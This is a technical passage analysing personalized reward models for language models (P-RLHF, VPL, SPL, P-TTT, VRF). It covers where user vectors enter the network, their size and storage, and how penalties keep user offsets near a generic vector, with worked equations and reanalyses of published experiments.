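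A soft prompt changes the hidden states of the text, so the language model has to process the text again for each user. Scoring 20 responses for 1,000 users therefore takes 20,000 full passes through the model. If the vector enters after the language model, the same job takes 20 full passes and 20,000 small calculations.

A full pass through a 7-billion-parameter model takes roughly 7 trillion arithmetic operations for a 500-token text, about two per parameter per token. An inner product with a hidden state of 4,096 numbers takes about 8,000 operations. The multilayer network in VPL takes more than that, but far fewer than another pass through the language model.

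Late entry saves computation only when more than one person judges the same text, for instance when a developer wants to find a response that suits most of a group. An assistant that drafts 20 responses for one user and keeps the best has to process all 20 with either design, and the soft prompt adds just one position to each.

Late entry also reduces the compute needed to learn a new user's vector. The developer can compute the hidden states of the labelled responses once and reuse them for every training step. With a soft prompt, each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the whole language model, even if only the user's vector changes. Li and colleagues' training objective can score each comparison twice, once with the worker's vector and once with the generic vector, which takes four passes through the language model instead of two. With late entry, two would be enough.

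A developer could reduce the computation a soft prompt requires by placing it after the text. In most language models, tokens attend only to earlier positions, so the text's hidden states would be the same for every user and could be stored. The model would then need to compute only one extra position per user. The vector could still select information from every token at every layer, but could no longer change how the model processes the text.

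### Adding the vector to a language model's outputs

Adding a user term has a different effect when a model outputs scores for several options instead of one reward. The model converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities, so the user term changes the probabilities only if it adds more to some logits than to others.

Li and colleagues mention a design of this kind for DPO, where the language model itself defines the reward. A linear layer combines the user's vector with the last hidden state before the model predicts the next token. If the result goes straight to the output layer, the user's vector adds a number to each token's logit that is fixed for that token. These additions don't cancel when two responses are compared, because the responses contain different tokens. They could make the model use fewer exclamation marks for one user, or stop sooner by making the end-of-text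 token more likely. But they shift the odds between any two tokens by the same factor in every context, so they can't directly represent a preference for brief answers to factual questions and detailed answers to requests for advice. Li and colleagues used a soft prompt in their DPO experiments too.

A federated version of VPL adds the user's term to just two logits, with worse consequences. In federated learning, users' devices keep their own data and send only model updates and summary statistics to a central server. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, describe a selector trained this way. A language model receives a conversation and two responses, labelled A and B, with an instruction to name the better one. A small network $k$ turns $z$ into two numbers and adds them to the logits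 $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ for the two letters. The probability of choosing A is then

$$P(A \mid z) = \sigma\big(\ell_A - \ell_B + k_A(z) - k_B(z)\big)$$

The network $k$ receives no information about the responses except through $z$, so for a given user vector it adds a constant preference for one position. Suppose the language model favors neither a short response nor a long one, and the user's term adds 2 in favor of A. The selector then picks the short response with probability 0.88 when it is A, and with probability 0.12 when the developer swaps the two. The average over both orders is 0.5, so the user's term adds no preference about length.

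The same problem arises when the language model does have a preference. Let $s$ be its log-odds in favor of one response, whichever position that response is in, and let $t$ be the user's shift toward A. Averaged over the two orders, the probability of choosing that response is

$$\tfrac12\big[\sigma(s+t) + \sigma(s-t)\big]$$

This average is above 50% whenever $s$ is positive, whatever the value of $t$, so no user vector can reverse the ranking. A large shift only moves the average toward 50%. A reward model that scores each response separately can't develop this position bias, because it never receives the labels A and B.

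The selector can still reduce its training loss because of how Koo and colleagues compute $z$. During training, they subtract the rejected response's hidden state from the chosen one's in a labelled pair, encode the difference as $z$, and use $z$ to predict the choice in that same pair. The two hidden states come from different positions in one input, so their difference may reveal whether the chosen response was A or B. The encoder could pass on that label without learning anything about the user's taste. During training, VPL instead predicts a choice from the user's other labels.

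One of Koo and colleagues' additions increases the incentive for this shortcut. When training the smaller of their two models, they remove the language model's own logits half the time, so that the selector has to predict from $z$ alone. If the order of the responses is random, the selector can beat 50% accuracy on those steps only if $z$ contains information about the particular pair, which a vector representing only the user would not.

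The reported results don't settle whether the selector personalizes, because Koo and colleagues evaluated generated text instead of the selector's accuracy. They used the selector to train a language model and had GPT-4o compare its responses with the original model's. With ten clients and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the trained model won 73.2% of comparisons on helpfulness, against 51.7% with a selector that had no user vector. The trained language model also receives $z$, which a small network adds to its input token vectors, so $z$ can interact with the text there. But the model learns from the selector's choices, and for a fixed $z$ those can differ between users only by position. The higher win rates may therefore come from something other than a learned difference in users' tastes.

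### Evidence on which entry point works best

None of the papers on these designs compares a soft prompt, an inner product and concatenation with everything else held fixed. Comparing P-RLHF's results with VPL's wouldn't isolate the effect of this choice, because the two methods also differ in their data, their language models and how they obtain the user's vector.

The closest evidence comes from experiments in *Swap-guided Preference Learning* that turn the modulation layer on and off. The paper doesn't describe how $z$ enters the network when modulation is off, though VPL's concatenation is the likely answer. SPL has two other components, which act on the encoder. A guidance loss pushes apart the vectors of users with opposite choices, and a flow gives $z$ a more flexible distribution than a Gaussian. The table shows accuracy on UltraFeedback-P with four types of simulated user:

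| Model | Other components | Labels | Without modulation | With modulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | None (VPL) | Clean | 57.1% | 57.0% |
| Llama 8B | Guidance loss | Clean | 57.2% | 56.9% |
| Llama 8B | Flow | Clean | 59.1% | 62.1% |
| Llama 8B | Guidance loss and flow | Clean | 62.1% | 62.2% |
| Llama 3B | Guidance loss and flow | 25% reversed | 58.1% | 61.4% |

An ordinary reward model reached 57.4% with the 8B model. Modulation made no useful difference in the first two rows because the encoder gave every user nearly the same vector. It also made little difference when both other components were present and the labels were clean.

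With the flow alone, modulation produced a three-point gain and raised the share of the vector's coordinates that varied between users from 11% to 93%, so it changed what the encoder learned as well as how the reward network used the vector. This is possibly because multiplying the response's features by a function of $z$ sends the encoder a gradient even when concatenation would send little or none. The paper also reports that accuracy rose faster early in training with modulation. But the guidance loss produced a similar gain without modulation, which suggests that where the vector enters can matter less once something else keeps the encoder informative.

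The paper interprets its experiment with reversed labels as evidence that modulation protects against mistakes. With modulation, the 3B model scored almost as high as the 61.6% it reached on clean labels. But the paper gives no clean-label result for the 3B model without modulation, so part of the 3.3-point gap may have nothing to do with noise. The 8B model's clean result is a poor substitute, because the two models respond differently to losing a component. Removing the guidance loss lowered the 3B model's score by 3.0 points and the 8B model's by only 0.1.

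## How large the vector is

The length of a user's vector depends partly on where it enters the network. A vector that replaces the final linear layer must be as long as the hidden state. A soft prompt consists of whole token embeddings, so its length is a multiple of the length of one token embedding. A vector concatenated with the response's embedding, or passed through a learned map, can have any length. Published experiments range from two numbers per user to more than 40,000.

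### Published sizes

In the current version of their paper, Li and colleagues give each user ten soft-prompt vectors in the main experiment and one in a comparison. Their language model there is GPT-J 6B, whose token vectors have 4,096 numbers each.

| Method | Language model or task | Numbers specific to one user |
|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF, ten soft-prompt vectors | GPT-J 6B | 40,960 |
| P-RLHF, one soft-prompt vector | GPT-J 6B | 4,096 |
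| P-RLHF, blend of five shared vectors | GPT-J 6B | 5 |
| VPL | Simulated control tasks | 8, 16 or 32 |
| VPL | GPT-2 | 512 |
| VPL | Llama-2-7B | 1,024 |
| SPL | Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 |

These vector sizes have little to do with how much the users' tastes vary. One of Poddar and colleagues' control tasks has 100 simulated users, each with a ranking of five places where a robot could put a bowl. Five numbers, one reward per place, would be enough to describe any such ranking, but the vectors had 8 to 32 numbers. The language tasks have only two or four kinds of user, but their vectors have 512 or 1,024 numbers. In both language setups, the vector's length matches the width of the pair encoder's hidden layer, so the network's dimensions probably determined it. For the control tasks, Poddar and colleagues tried all three sizes but reported only the best result, so their results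 don't show how accuracy changes with size.

### Storage

If each of $m$ users has $T$ soft-prompt vectors of $d$ numbers, the lookup table holds $(m+1)Td$ numbers, including one extra row for unknown users. PRISM, a dataset of real people's conversations with language models, has 1,500 participants. Storing ten vectors of 4,096 numbers for each participant takes 1,500 × 10 × 4,096, or about 61 million, numbers.

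The cluster design stores $K$ shared blocks of $Td$ numbers, plus $K$ weights for each user and for the extra row:

$$K\,(Td + m + 1)$$

Li and colleagues point out that this is a low-rank approximation of the full table. The saving grows with the number of users, because each new user adds $K$ numbers instead of 40,960:

| Users | Individual vectors | 10 shared blocks | 100 shared blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
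| 1,500 | 61 million | 0.42 million | 4.2 million |
| 1 million | 41 billion | 10.4 million | 104 million |

Storage is a weak reason to prefer short vectors. At two bytes per number, the table for 1,500 users takes 123 megabytes, less than 1% of the space for an 8-billion-parameter language model. The table for a million users takes 82 gigabytes, about five times as much as the model, but scoring a response requires only one user's 82 kilobytes, and the rest can stay on disk.

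The size comparison is different during training. Li and colleagues call their user model lightweight because it has far fewer trainable numbers than the language model, and their example is a PRISM model with ten clusters. A user model with a separate vector for each user doesn't necessarily have far fewer. The PRISM experiments fine-tune Llama-3-8B with LoRA at rank 8, which would train about 21 million numbers if applied to every weight matrix in the model's layers. A table of 61 million numbers would be about three times as large.

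Sharing vectors doesn't seem to have reduced quality on PRISM. GPT-4o, playing the users, compared responses from the personalized models with those from ordinary DPO. The personalized models won 61.8% of comparisons with ten shared blocks, 65.8% with 100 and 64.5% with individual vectors. But the test had only 76 samples, so the best and worst results differ by only three wins.

### The simulated length experiment

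The most direct evidence on vector size comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues relabelled ten workers' preferences so that seven workers, picked at random, preferred the longer Reddit summary and the other three preferred the shorter. They kept only pairs in which both summaries came from models fine-tuned on example summaries, because their own starting model had been trained that way.

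This left 23,299 training comparisons, 16,607 from the majority and 6,692 from the minority. Li and colleagues trained each model with DPO for two passes over these comparisons. They scored each model by the pairwise accuracy of its implicit reward on validation pairs. The ten workers supplied 4,921 of those pairs.

| Model | All ten workers | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 58.91% | 74.82% | 25.10% |
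| One soft-prompt vector | 88.78% | 85.92% | 94.15% |
| Ten soft-prompt vectors | 91.04% | 89.26% | 94.35% |
| Blend of five shared blocks | 91.12% | 89.24% | 94.78% |
| Blend of two shared blocks | 72.79% | 82.32% | 51.24% |

The first column pools all the comparisons, while the other two average over workers. The best strategy for a model that receives no information about the worker is to always rank the longer summary first, which would score 68.5% on the pooled comparisons. The models that score around 90% must therefore be using the user's vector.

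Adding one user vector raises accuracy by 30 points. Nine more add 2.3 points, or about 110 of the 4,921 comparisons, nearly all in the majority. Li and colleagues attribute this smaller gain to the greater expressivity of a longer soft prompt. That is possible, but every worker in a group follows the same rule, so there is nothing more about the workers to express. The extra vectors may instead help the network apply the rule by giving the attention layers more positions to draw on. The gain could also be due to chance, because the reported standard errors measure variation between workers, not between training runs.

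Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with the top 40 workers, of whom 26 preferred long summaries and 14 preferred short ones. Ordinary DPO reached 54.91% accuracy, compared with 92.97% for ten soft-prompt vectors and 91.74% for five shared blocks. The larger group supplied 38,065 training comparisons, so the 30 additional workers contributed about 490 each, compared with 2,330 for each of the original ten. Accuracy stayed high even though most workers had far fewer labels. The additional data also gave the shared network more training steps, which may have partly offset the shortage of labels per worker.

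The experiment shows that the method can distinguish people who hold opposite and perfectly consistent preferences about one visible property. It provides much less evidence about whether 4,096 numbers, or 40,960, are enough to represent a real person's tastes.

### Why two shared blocks did badly

The blend of two shared blocks scored 18 points lower than the blend of five. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the greater flexibility that more clusters allow in modelling users' preferences. But this population has only two kinds of worker, and two blocks are enough to tell them apart.

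The design with two shared blocks can represent a good solution, but training failed to find it. Such a solution can be built from the trained model with ten individual vectors per worker. The first shared block holds a copy of the vectors of worker 1, who prefers long summaries, and the second holds a copy of those of worker 4, who prefers short ones. Every majority worker gets the weights (1, 0), and every minority worker gets (0, 1). Workers in the same group follow the same rule, so this model should score about 91%, like the one it was copied from.

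Half of the training loss uses the generic vector for unknown users, which should produce the milder preference for length that ordinary DPO learns. This vector has to be a blend of the same two blocks, but it can use weights such as (0.8, 0.2), so it doesn't need a third block.

The results for individual workers also suggest a training problem. The minority's average of 51.24% has a standard error of 9.30 points over three workers, which implies a standard deviation of about 16 points. With five blocks, the same three workers differed by a fraction of a point. All three follow the same rule, so if two blocks were too few to express a preference for short summaries, their results should have been about equally poor. Instead, training seems to have found suitable weights for some of them but not others.

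Two blocks failed for ten workers (five per block) even though five blocks worked for 40 workers (eight per block), so the problem isn't that too many workers shared each block either. Li and colleagues also observed that accuracy rose much more slowly with two blocks than in their other personalized models.

The way gradients reach the weights may explain the slow progress. Let $g_u$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the user's blended vector $e_u$. The gradient with respect to the user's weight on block $v_k$ is then

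$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{u,k}} = v_k \cdot g_u$$

Changing a user's weights can only move $e_u$ along the shared blocks. If the blocks start out random, each one is nearly perpendicular to the direction that would help, as almost any two random directions are in a space of 40,960 dimensions. The expected improvement from a first small step in the weights is proportional to the number of blocks, so five blocks give 2.5 times as much as two. The blocks also move during training, but the majority supplies 71% of the comparisons, so in a model with two blocks, both may at first move toward the majority's preference for long summaries.

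This mechanism is a guess. Repeating the run from several random starts would show how often training with two blocks fails, and starting from the copied vectors would show whether the good solution is stable. Li and colleagues' explanation may still hold for real populations, where people differ in more than one way.

### Stored numbers and directions

The number of entries in a user vector is an upper limit on the number of independent ways in which users can differ, and a trained model may use far fewer. Suppose three users have the vectors (1, 2, −1), (2, 4, −2) and (−1, −2, 1). The second and third vectors are multiples of the first, so the users differ along a single direction, and one number per user would carry the same information.

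The differences among $n$ users' vectors span at most $n-1$ directions. The ten workers in the length experiment can therefore differ along at most nine directions, even though the table stores 40,960 numbers for each worker. Since the workers fall into two groups, one direction would be enough to separate them. A developer can count the directions by subtracting the average vector from every row of the table and computing the singular values of the result. This count can overestimate how many directions the model uses, since the reward network may ignore some. The surest check is to remove a direction from all the vectors and see whether the predictions get worse.

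*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* measures the share of a vector's coordinates whose average value varies noticeably between samples of users' labels. On the data with four kinds of simulated user, this share was 96% for SPL with the 8-billion-parameter model, or about 985 of the 1,024 coordinates. It was zero for VPL, so a vector can be long and still carry no information. Four kinds of user can be told apart with three directions or fewer, and a single direction can change every coordinate at once, as in the example with three users, so the 96% doesn't mean that SPL found 985 different aspects of taste. Some of the variation may also reflect which comparisons the encoder received, since two users of the same kind usually supply different ones.

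The gap between stored size and directions is even wider in P-TTT, a method that gives each user a modified weight matrix instead of a vector. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, start from a weight matrix $W_0$ of the language model and change it a little for each of the user's labelled comparisons. Let $k_i^+$ and $k_i^-$ be the inputs to this matrix at the end of the preferred and the rejected response, let $v$ be a learned vector that is the same for all users, and let $\eta$ be the step size. After $m$ comparisons the user's matrix is

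$$W_u = W_0 + \eta\, v \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} (k_i^+ - k_i^-)\Big)^{\!\top}$$

In Llama-3.2-1B, one of the two language models used, the matrix has 2,048 × 8,192 entries, almost 17 million. But all users share $W_0$ and $v$, so only the sum in brackets, a vector of 8,192 numbers, is specific to the user. The change to the matrix has rank one however many comparisons the user labels. P-TTT adapts such a matrix in every sixth layer, so each user is represented by a few vectors of 8,192 numbers.

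Vector length is unlikely to be why methods like VPL do poorly, at least on simulated users. Wang and colleagues suggest that a single compact vector loses detail about the user, but in their own results MRM did well with only a small set of weights for each user, applied to shared reward functions. With Llama-3.2-1B and the two-user version of UltraFeedback-P, MRM scored 70.7% and P-TTT 74.5%, while VPL scored 50.2% and SPL 50.6%, both about chance. A single number is enough to distinguish two kinds of user, so VPL and SPL more likely failed to get the right information into the vector, or to use it in the reward.

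### How many labels a vector needs

A longer vector can hold more information about a person, but that information has to come from the person's labels. Eight comparisons have at most 2⁸ = 256 patterns of answers, so an encoder can produce at most 256 different results for users who answer the same eight comparisons, whether the vector has eight numbers or 1,024.

A similar limit applies to a lookup table. When the reward is an inner product and developers use plain gradient descent, each label moves the user's row along a single direction, so $n$ labels can move it only within a space of at most $n$ dimensions. The row keeps its starting values in the remaining directions, although the network's response to them can change as it learns from other users.

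The number of labels also determines how precisely a model can estimate each direction. Consider one weight and comparisons in which the two options differ by 1 in the corresponding feature. Each choice supplies at most 0.25 units of information about the weight, because $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$. The standard error after $n$ labels is therefore at least about $2/\sqrt{n}$:

| Labels from one user | Smallest standard error of one weight |
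|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 0.71 |
| 490 | 0.09 |
| 2,330 | 0.04 |

A weight of 1 means that the user picks the option with more of the feature 73% of the time. Four labels are barely enough to distinguish this user from one who doesn't care about the feature, but with 490 labels the difference is clear.

The workers in the length experiment were much easier to learn about. They never contradicted themselves, so a single comparison reveals which group a worker belongs to. Their thousands of labels mainly trained the shared network to recognize length and respond to the vectors, so the experiment doesn't show how many labels a new user would have to provide.

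Real data can be far sparser. Li and colleagues' training set from PRISM has 6,431 comparisons, or just over four per person if divided among all 1,500 participants. The true average is somewhat higher because they kept some participants out of training. Four labels can't determine 40,960 numbers, or even the ten weights of a model with ten shared blocks. Most of the information behind the model's predictions for such a user has to come from other people's labels.

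## The generic vector and the pull toward it

One way to let a user with few labels benefit from other people's is to start everyone from the same generic vector $e_0$ and learn how each person differs from it. In the individual design of Li and colleagues, a user's vector is

$$e_u = e_0 + o_u$$

where the offset $o_u$ belongs to that user alone. Someone with no labels has no offset and gets $e_0$.

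A developer has two separate problems to solve: making the generic vector $e_0$ work well by itself, and keeping each user's offset from it small until there is enough evidence for a large one. P-RLHF's training loss addresses only the first. Writing a user's vector as $e_0$ plus an offset doesn't solve the second, because any vector can be written that way.

### A loss with two parts

Li and colleagues score each comparison once with the vector of the person who labelled it and once with $e_0$. Write $\Delta r(e)$ for the preferred response's reward minus the rejected one's when the network receives the vector $e$. The loss is then

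$$L = -\sum_i \Big[\alpha \log \sigma\big(\Delta r_i(e_{u_i})\big) + (1-\alpha)\log\sigma\big(\Delta r_i(e_0)\big)\Big]$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The term with $e_0$ is the user-agnostic loss. It uses the same labels but ignores who gave them. The two terms train different parameters:

| Term | Weight | Offset $o_u$ | Generic vector $e_0$ | Shared network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with the user's vector | $\alpha$ | Trained | Trained | Trained |
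| User-agnostic loss | $1-\alpha$ | Not trained | Trained | Trained |

Let $g_u$ be the gradient of the loss on user $u$'s labels with respect to $e_u$, and $g_0$ the gradient of the user-agnostic loss with respect to $e_0$, both before weighting. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_u} = \alpha\, g_u, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_0} = \alpha \sum_u g_u + (1-\alpha)\, g_0$$

Each user's offset learns from that user's labels alone, while $e_0$ learns from everyone's. The user-agnostic loss changes a user's vector because the vector includes $e_0$, but training can adjust the offset to cancel that change.

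With $\alpha = 1$, the loss doesn't determine $e_0$, because adding any vector to $e_0$ and subtracting it from every offset leaves all the users' vectors, and so the loss, unchanged. Where $e_0$ ends up depends on how training proceeds. In plain gradient descent, each step in $e_0$ is the sum of the steps in the offsets, so with ten users $e_0$ moves 10/11 as far as the average user vector, in the same direction. This may produce a sensible $e_0$, but training never scores a response with $e_0$ alone, and in a nonlinear network the average of ten vectors that work may not work itself.

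A developer could avoid scoring every comparison twice by picking one of the two vectors at random for each one, using the user's own with probability $\alpha$. The loss is the same on average but noisier.

### What stops an offset from growing

Suppose a generic user's reward for a long answer is 1 higher than for a short one. A new user labels three such pairs and picks the short answer each time. The developer freezes the network and $e_0$ and fits only this user's offset, which adds a number $o$ to the gap, so the predicted chance of picking the long answer is $\sigma(1+o)$. The loss on the three labels and its derivative are

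$$3\log\big(1+e^{1+o}\big), \qquad 3\,\sigma(1+o)$$

The derivative is positive for every $o$, so a lower offset always reduces the loss. The best value is minus infinity, where the model assigns probability 1 to this person choosing the short answer. Changing $\alpha$ doesn't prevent this, because the user-agnostic loss doesn't contain $o$ and $\alpha$ only multiplies the derivative by a positive constant.

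The offset stays finite because training stops after a finite number of steps. With a learning rate of 0.1, it is about −1.6 after 10 steps, −4.3 after 100 and −6.7 after 1,000. If a developer uses no other restraint, the number of training steps determines how strongly three labels influence the model's predictions.

This divergence happens only when all the labels agree, which is common with so few labels. Someone whose tastes exactly match the generic vector picks the long answer 73% of the time, so three of their labels will all agree 41% of the time. Without any restraint, the model would infer an extreme taste from that coincidence.

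A penalty on the size of the offset fixes this. With $\tfrac12 o^2$ added to the loss, the derivative becomes $3\sigma(1+o) + o$, which is zero at about $o = -1.29$. The predicted chance of picking the short answer rises from 0.27 to 0.57. The offset grows as the user supplies more labels:

| Labels, all for the short answer | Offset with penalty $\tfrac12 o^2$ | Predicted chance of picking short |
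|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 1 | −0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | −1.29 | 0.57 |
| 10 | −2.24 | 0.78 |
| 100 | −4.14 | 0.96 |

The penalty determines how many labels it takes to reverse the generic ranking. Here, two labels produce a tie and a third reverses the order. Without the penalty, one label would reverse it if training ran long enough.

The general form of the penalty is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|o_u\|^2$, where a larger $\lambda$ keeps users closer to $e_0$. After three labels for the short answer, the predicted chance of picking the short answer is 0.90 with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.31 with $\lambda = 10$. Minimizing the penalized loss gives the most probable offset if people's offsets follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$, so a population with more varied tastes calls for a smaller $\lambda$. A developer can choose $\lambda$ by treating some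 existing users as new, fitting their offsets from a few of their labels and checking the predictions on the rest of their labels.

Once there is a penalty, $\alpha$ affects the size of the offset because it reduces the weight of the user's labels relative to the penalty. In the example with three labels and $\alpha = 0.5$, the offset settles at −0.82 instead of −1.29, and the chance of picking short is only 0.45. A developer who tunes $\alpha$ to improve the generic vector also has to change $\lambda$, or the personalization will get weaker.

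The penalty is also easier to interpret when the shared network is frozen. If the network and the offsets train together and the reward is an inner product, the network can double its hidden states while the vectors halve, which leaves every reward unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter. The developer therefore has to limit the network's scale too, or the penalty will mostly shrink the stored numbers.

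### Weight decay and starting values

Many training programs already use weight decay, a kind of size penalty that shrinks each trainable number slightly toward zero at every step. If the table's rows are offsets, weight decay pulls every user toward $e_0$. If the rows are complete user vectors, it pulls every user toward a vector of zeros, which may not represent anyone.

At usual settings, weight decay barely pulls user vectors toward $e_0$. At each step, the common optimizer AdamW shrinks every parameter by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay rate. Li and colleagues don't list a decay rate for their length experiment, but they used a learning rate of at most 0.00005 and about 1,460 steps. With a typical decay rate of 0.01, weight decay would have shrunk an offset by less than 0.1% over the whole run. A useful pull toward $e_0$ needs either a much larger decay rate for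 the offsets than for the rest of the network or an explicit penalty, which their loss doesn't include.

A penalty also removes noise from the starting values, which change little when a user has only a few labels. In an earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues started the user vectors at the vectors of randomly chosen words, which sped up training compared with random numbers. But if each user's offset starts at a different word's vector, a user with three labels keeps most of that arbitrary difference. Starting every offset at zero avoids the problem without a penalty, and $e_0$ can still start at a word's vector.

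### The pull in VPL

VPL has no offsets, but its Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty similarly pulls each user's embedding toward the prior's mean, which takes the place of $e_0$. If the encoder's variance stays fixed and the prior is a standard Gaussian, the penalty on the mean $\mu$ of each coordinate is $\tfrac12\mu^2$, the same as in the example above.

Poddar and colleagues also learned the prior's mean and variance in their control tasks, and found that this improved performance and stability. For any set of users, the KL penalty is lowest when the prior's mean equals the average of the means inferred for them, so training moves the prior's mean toward that average. The penalty's weight $\beta$ went through four equal cycles between 0 and 1 over the training run.

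In the language experiments, $\beta$ was only 0.0001 on Pets and 0 on UltraFeedback-P, so VPL's main language result involved no pull toward a prior. Poddar and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.001, but VPL has no table of user vectors, so the decay acts only on the network weights. With a learning rate of 0.0001, it shrinks them by about 0.1% per 10,000 steps.

A small $\beta$ is less extreme than it looks, because VPL adds the penalty to the loss of every comparison it predicts, whereas the example above counts it once for all of a user's labels. If every label points the same way, a per-comparison weight of $\beta$ allows the same shift as $1/\beta$ labels in the table. A weight of 1 therefore keeps the chance of picking short at 0.40 no matter how many labels the user gives, while a weight of 0.0001 lets it exceed 0.999. In the two-user version of UltraFeedback-P, each simulated user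 labelled about 4,000 pairs, so counting the penalty once per user would correspond to a weight of about 1/4,000, which is closer to 0.0001 than to 1. A weight of zero is still different, because nothing then pulls a user's vector back toward the center when evidence is missing.

An encoder needs the pull less than a lookup table does. A table row is trained on the same labels it has to predict, so an extreme offset always scores well in training. VPL's encoder takes some of a user's labels as input and has to predict a different one. If only 60% of the training users who picked three short answers also picked short the next time, a vector that gives short a probability of 0.99 scores worse than one that gives it 0.6. The encoder can therefore learn from the data how much three labels reveal about the next choice. This requires a wide variety of training users, which two or four simulated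 types with no moderate tastes don't provide.

With $\beta$ at zero, VPL also lacks a vector for an unknown user. Nothing ties the encoder's outputs to the prior, so a vector drawn from the prior, or the prior's mean, may be unlike any the reward network received in training. VPL's loss has no term like P-RLHF's user-agnostic loss to make up for this.

### What the 2026 methods pull toward

SPL keeps VPL's pull toward a standard Gaussian. *Swap-guided Preference Learning* varies its weight by a factor of 100. These are the results with the 3-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback-P with two types of user, where "active" is the share of the vector's coordinates that vary between users:

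| KL weight | VPL accuracy | VPL active | SPL accuracy | SPL active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000003 | 62.0% | 0% | 62.6% | 73% |
| 0.000003 | 62.4% | 88% | 63.3% | 93% |
| 0.00003 | 62.3% | 14% | 62.7% | 70% |

In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, changing the weight never moved either method's accuracy by more than 0.7 points, for both model sizes and both versions of the dataset. More surprisingly, VPL's vector carried no information at the weakest setting, which should have been the safest if the problem were too strong a pull.

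The optimizer might explain part of this. Adam and its variants divide each gradient by its recent size. If the reward network stops using the user's vector, the encoder's only remaining gradient comes from the KL penalty, and dividing that gradient by its size largely cancels the penalty's weight. Even a very small weight could then pull every user's vector to the center. This doesn't explain why VPL did better at the middle weight than at the other two, and the results come from only three random seeds.

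SPL also changes what the center represents. Its guidance loss trains the encoder to give opposite mean vectors to a user and to an imaginary user who makes the reverse choice on every pair. The aim is for the reward network to predict reversed probabilities for the two. If it did so exactly, it would have to predict 50% for every pair at the zero vector, which is its own opposite. SPL would then pull users toward having no preferences instead of toward average ones. The loss doesn't force the reward network to be symmetric in this way, and the network may well learn that nearly everyone prefers a correct answer, but to that extent it would depart from SPL's aim.

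The prior in VRF, the method of Lee and colleagues, is an equal mixture of $K$ Gaussians, one for each shared reward function, so it has no single center. The model learns the Gaussians' positions. Suppose two of them sit at −2 and +2 with a standard deviation of 1, and a user's labels suggest a position of 1.5. A standard Gaussian prior would pull this user toward 0, where few people may be. The mixture pulls them toward +2, the nearer group. This makes sense if tastes cluster, but it exaggerates the taste of someone who is between two groups. A further loss term keeps the Gaussians apart, since otherwise they could all merge into one generic center.

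VRF also limits extreme users because its weights on the $K$ reward functions are positive and sum to 1, so a user's reward gap always lies between the smallest and largest of the $K$ gaps. Three consistent labels can't make the user's gap grow without bound unless the shared functions' gaps do too.

During training, Lee and colleagues also reduce the predicted gap when the $K$ functions disagree. If $m$ is the weighted average of their gaps and $s^2$ the weighted variance, the prediction is

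$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

For a user with equal weights on two functions whose gaps are 3 and −1, $m$ is 1, $s^2$ is 4, and the prediction falls from 0.73 to 0.65. The adjustment moves the probability toward 50%, regardless of what a generic user would prefer, and never changes which response ranks first.

VRF's formulas don't cover a user with no labels, because the product of Gaussians needs at least one comparison. A developer could give such a user equal weights on all the reward functions, or the average weights of existing users, but VRF isn't trained to work well with either.

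### Tests on simulated length preferences

Li and colleagues tested both parts of P-RLHF's design in the experiment where seven workers always prefer the longer summary and three the shorter. All three models in this table have ten soft-prompt vectors per worker:

| Model | Ten seen workers | Majority | Minority | Unseen workers, using $e_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offsets from $e_0$, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 91.04% | 89.26% | 94.35% | 55.34% |
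| Separate vectors without $e_0$, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 88.88% | 87.13% | 91.96% | 54.77% |
| Offsets from $e_0$, $\alpha = 1$ | 93.54% | 92.37% | 95.23% | 54.87% |

The model without $e_0$ still trains a generic vector for unknown users, but doesn't add it to the other users' vectors. Its accuracy on seen workers is 2.2 points lower and rose more slowly during training. Li and colleagues conclude that the common component helps the model learn individual preferences.

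The difference must come from training, because both designs can represent exactly the same user vectors. With $e_0$ included, a change that helps all ten workers can be made to all ten vectors at once. Such a change could make the network respond to length, which both groups need even though their preferences are opposite. Including $e_0$ also makes the user vectors take larger steps, so a higher learning rate for the separate vectors might close the gap, but Li and colleagues don't report testing this. The gap is about 106 of 4,921 comparisons, and they don't report repeated runs.

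Setting $\alpha$ to 1 raised accuracy on seen workers by 2.5 points. The network no longer has to give sensible scores for $e_0$, so all of its training goes toward the ten workers. However, the generic vector's accuracy on unseen workers fluctuated widely during training, as one would expect when the loss doesn't determine $e_0$. It was much steadier with $\alpha = 0.5$. The final accuracy of 54.87% with $\alpha = 1$ looks almost normal, but a developer who stopped at another step could have got a much worse generic vector.

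The experiment had no size penalty, but one would have made little difference. The three minority workers each supplied about 2,200 training comparisons, all consistent, which is enough evidence to outweigh any reasonable penalty. When Li and colleagues had the trained model summarize 50 posts for each worker, every summary for these three was empty. They count this as correct, because an empty summary is the shortest possible. Giving empty answers to a real user who had picked the shorter answer three times would be a serious mistake, and an offset trained for long enough without a penalty could produce them.

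### Whose preferences the generic vector represents

The user-agnostic loss trains $e_0$ to fit the pooled choices of everyone in the data, just as an ordinary reward model does, so when users disagree it learns the majority's preference. This differs from Li and colleagues' description of $e_0$ as capturing the preferences that users have in common, on matters such as factuality and safety.

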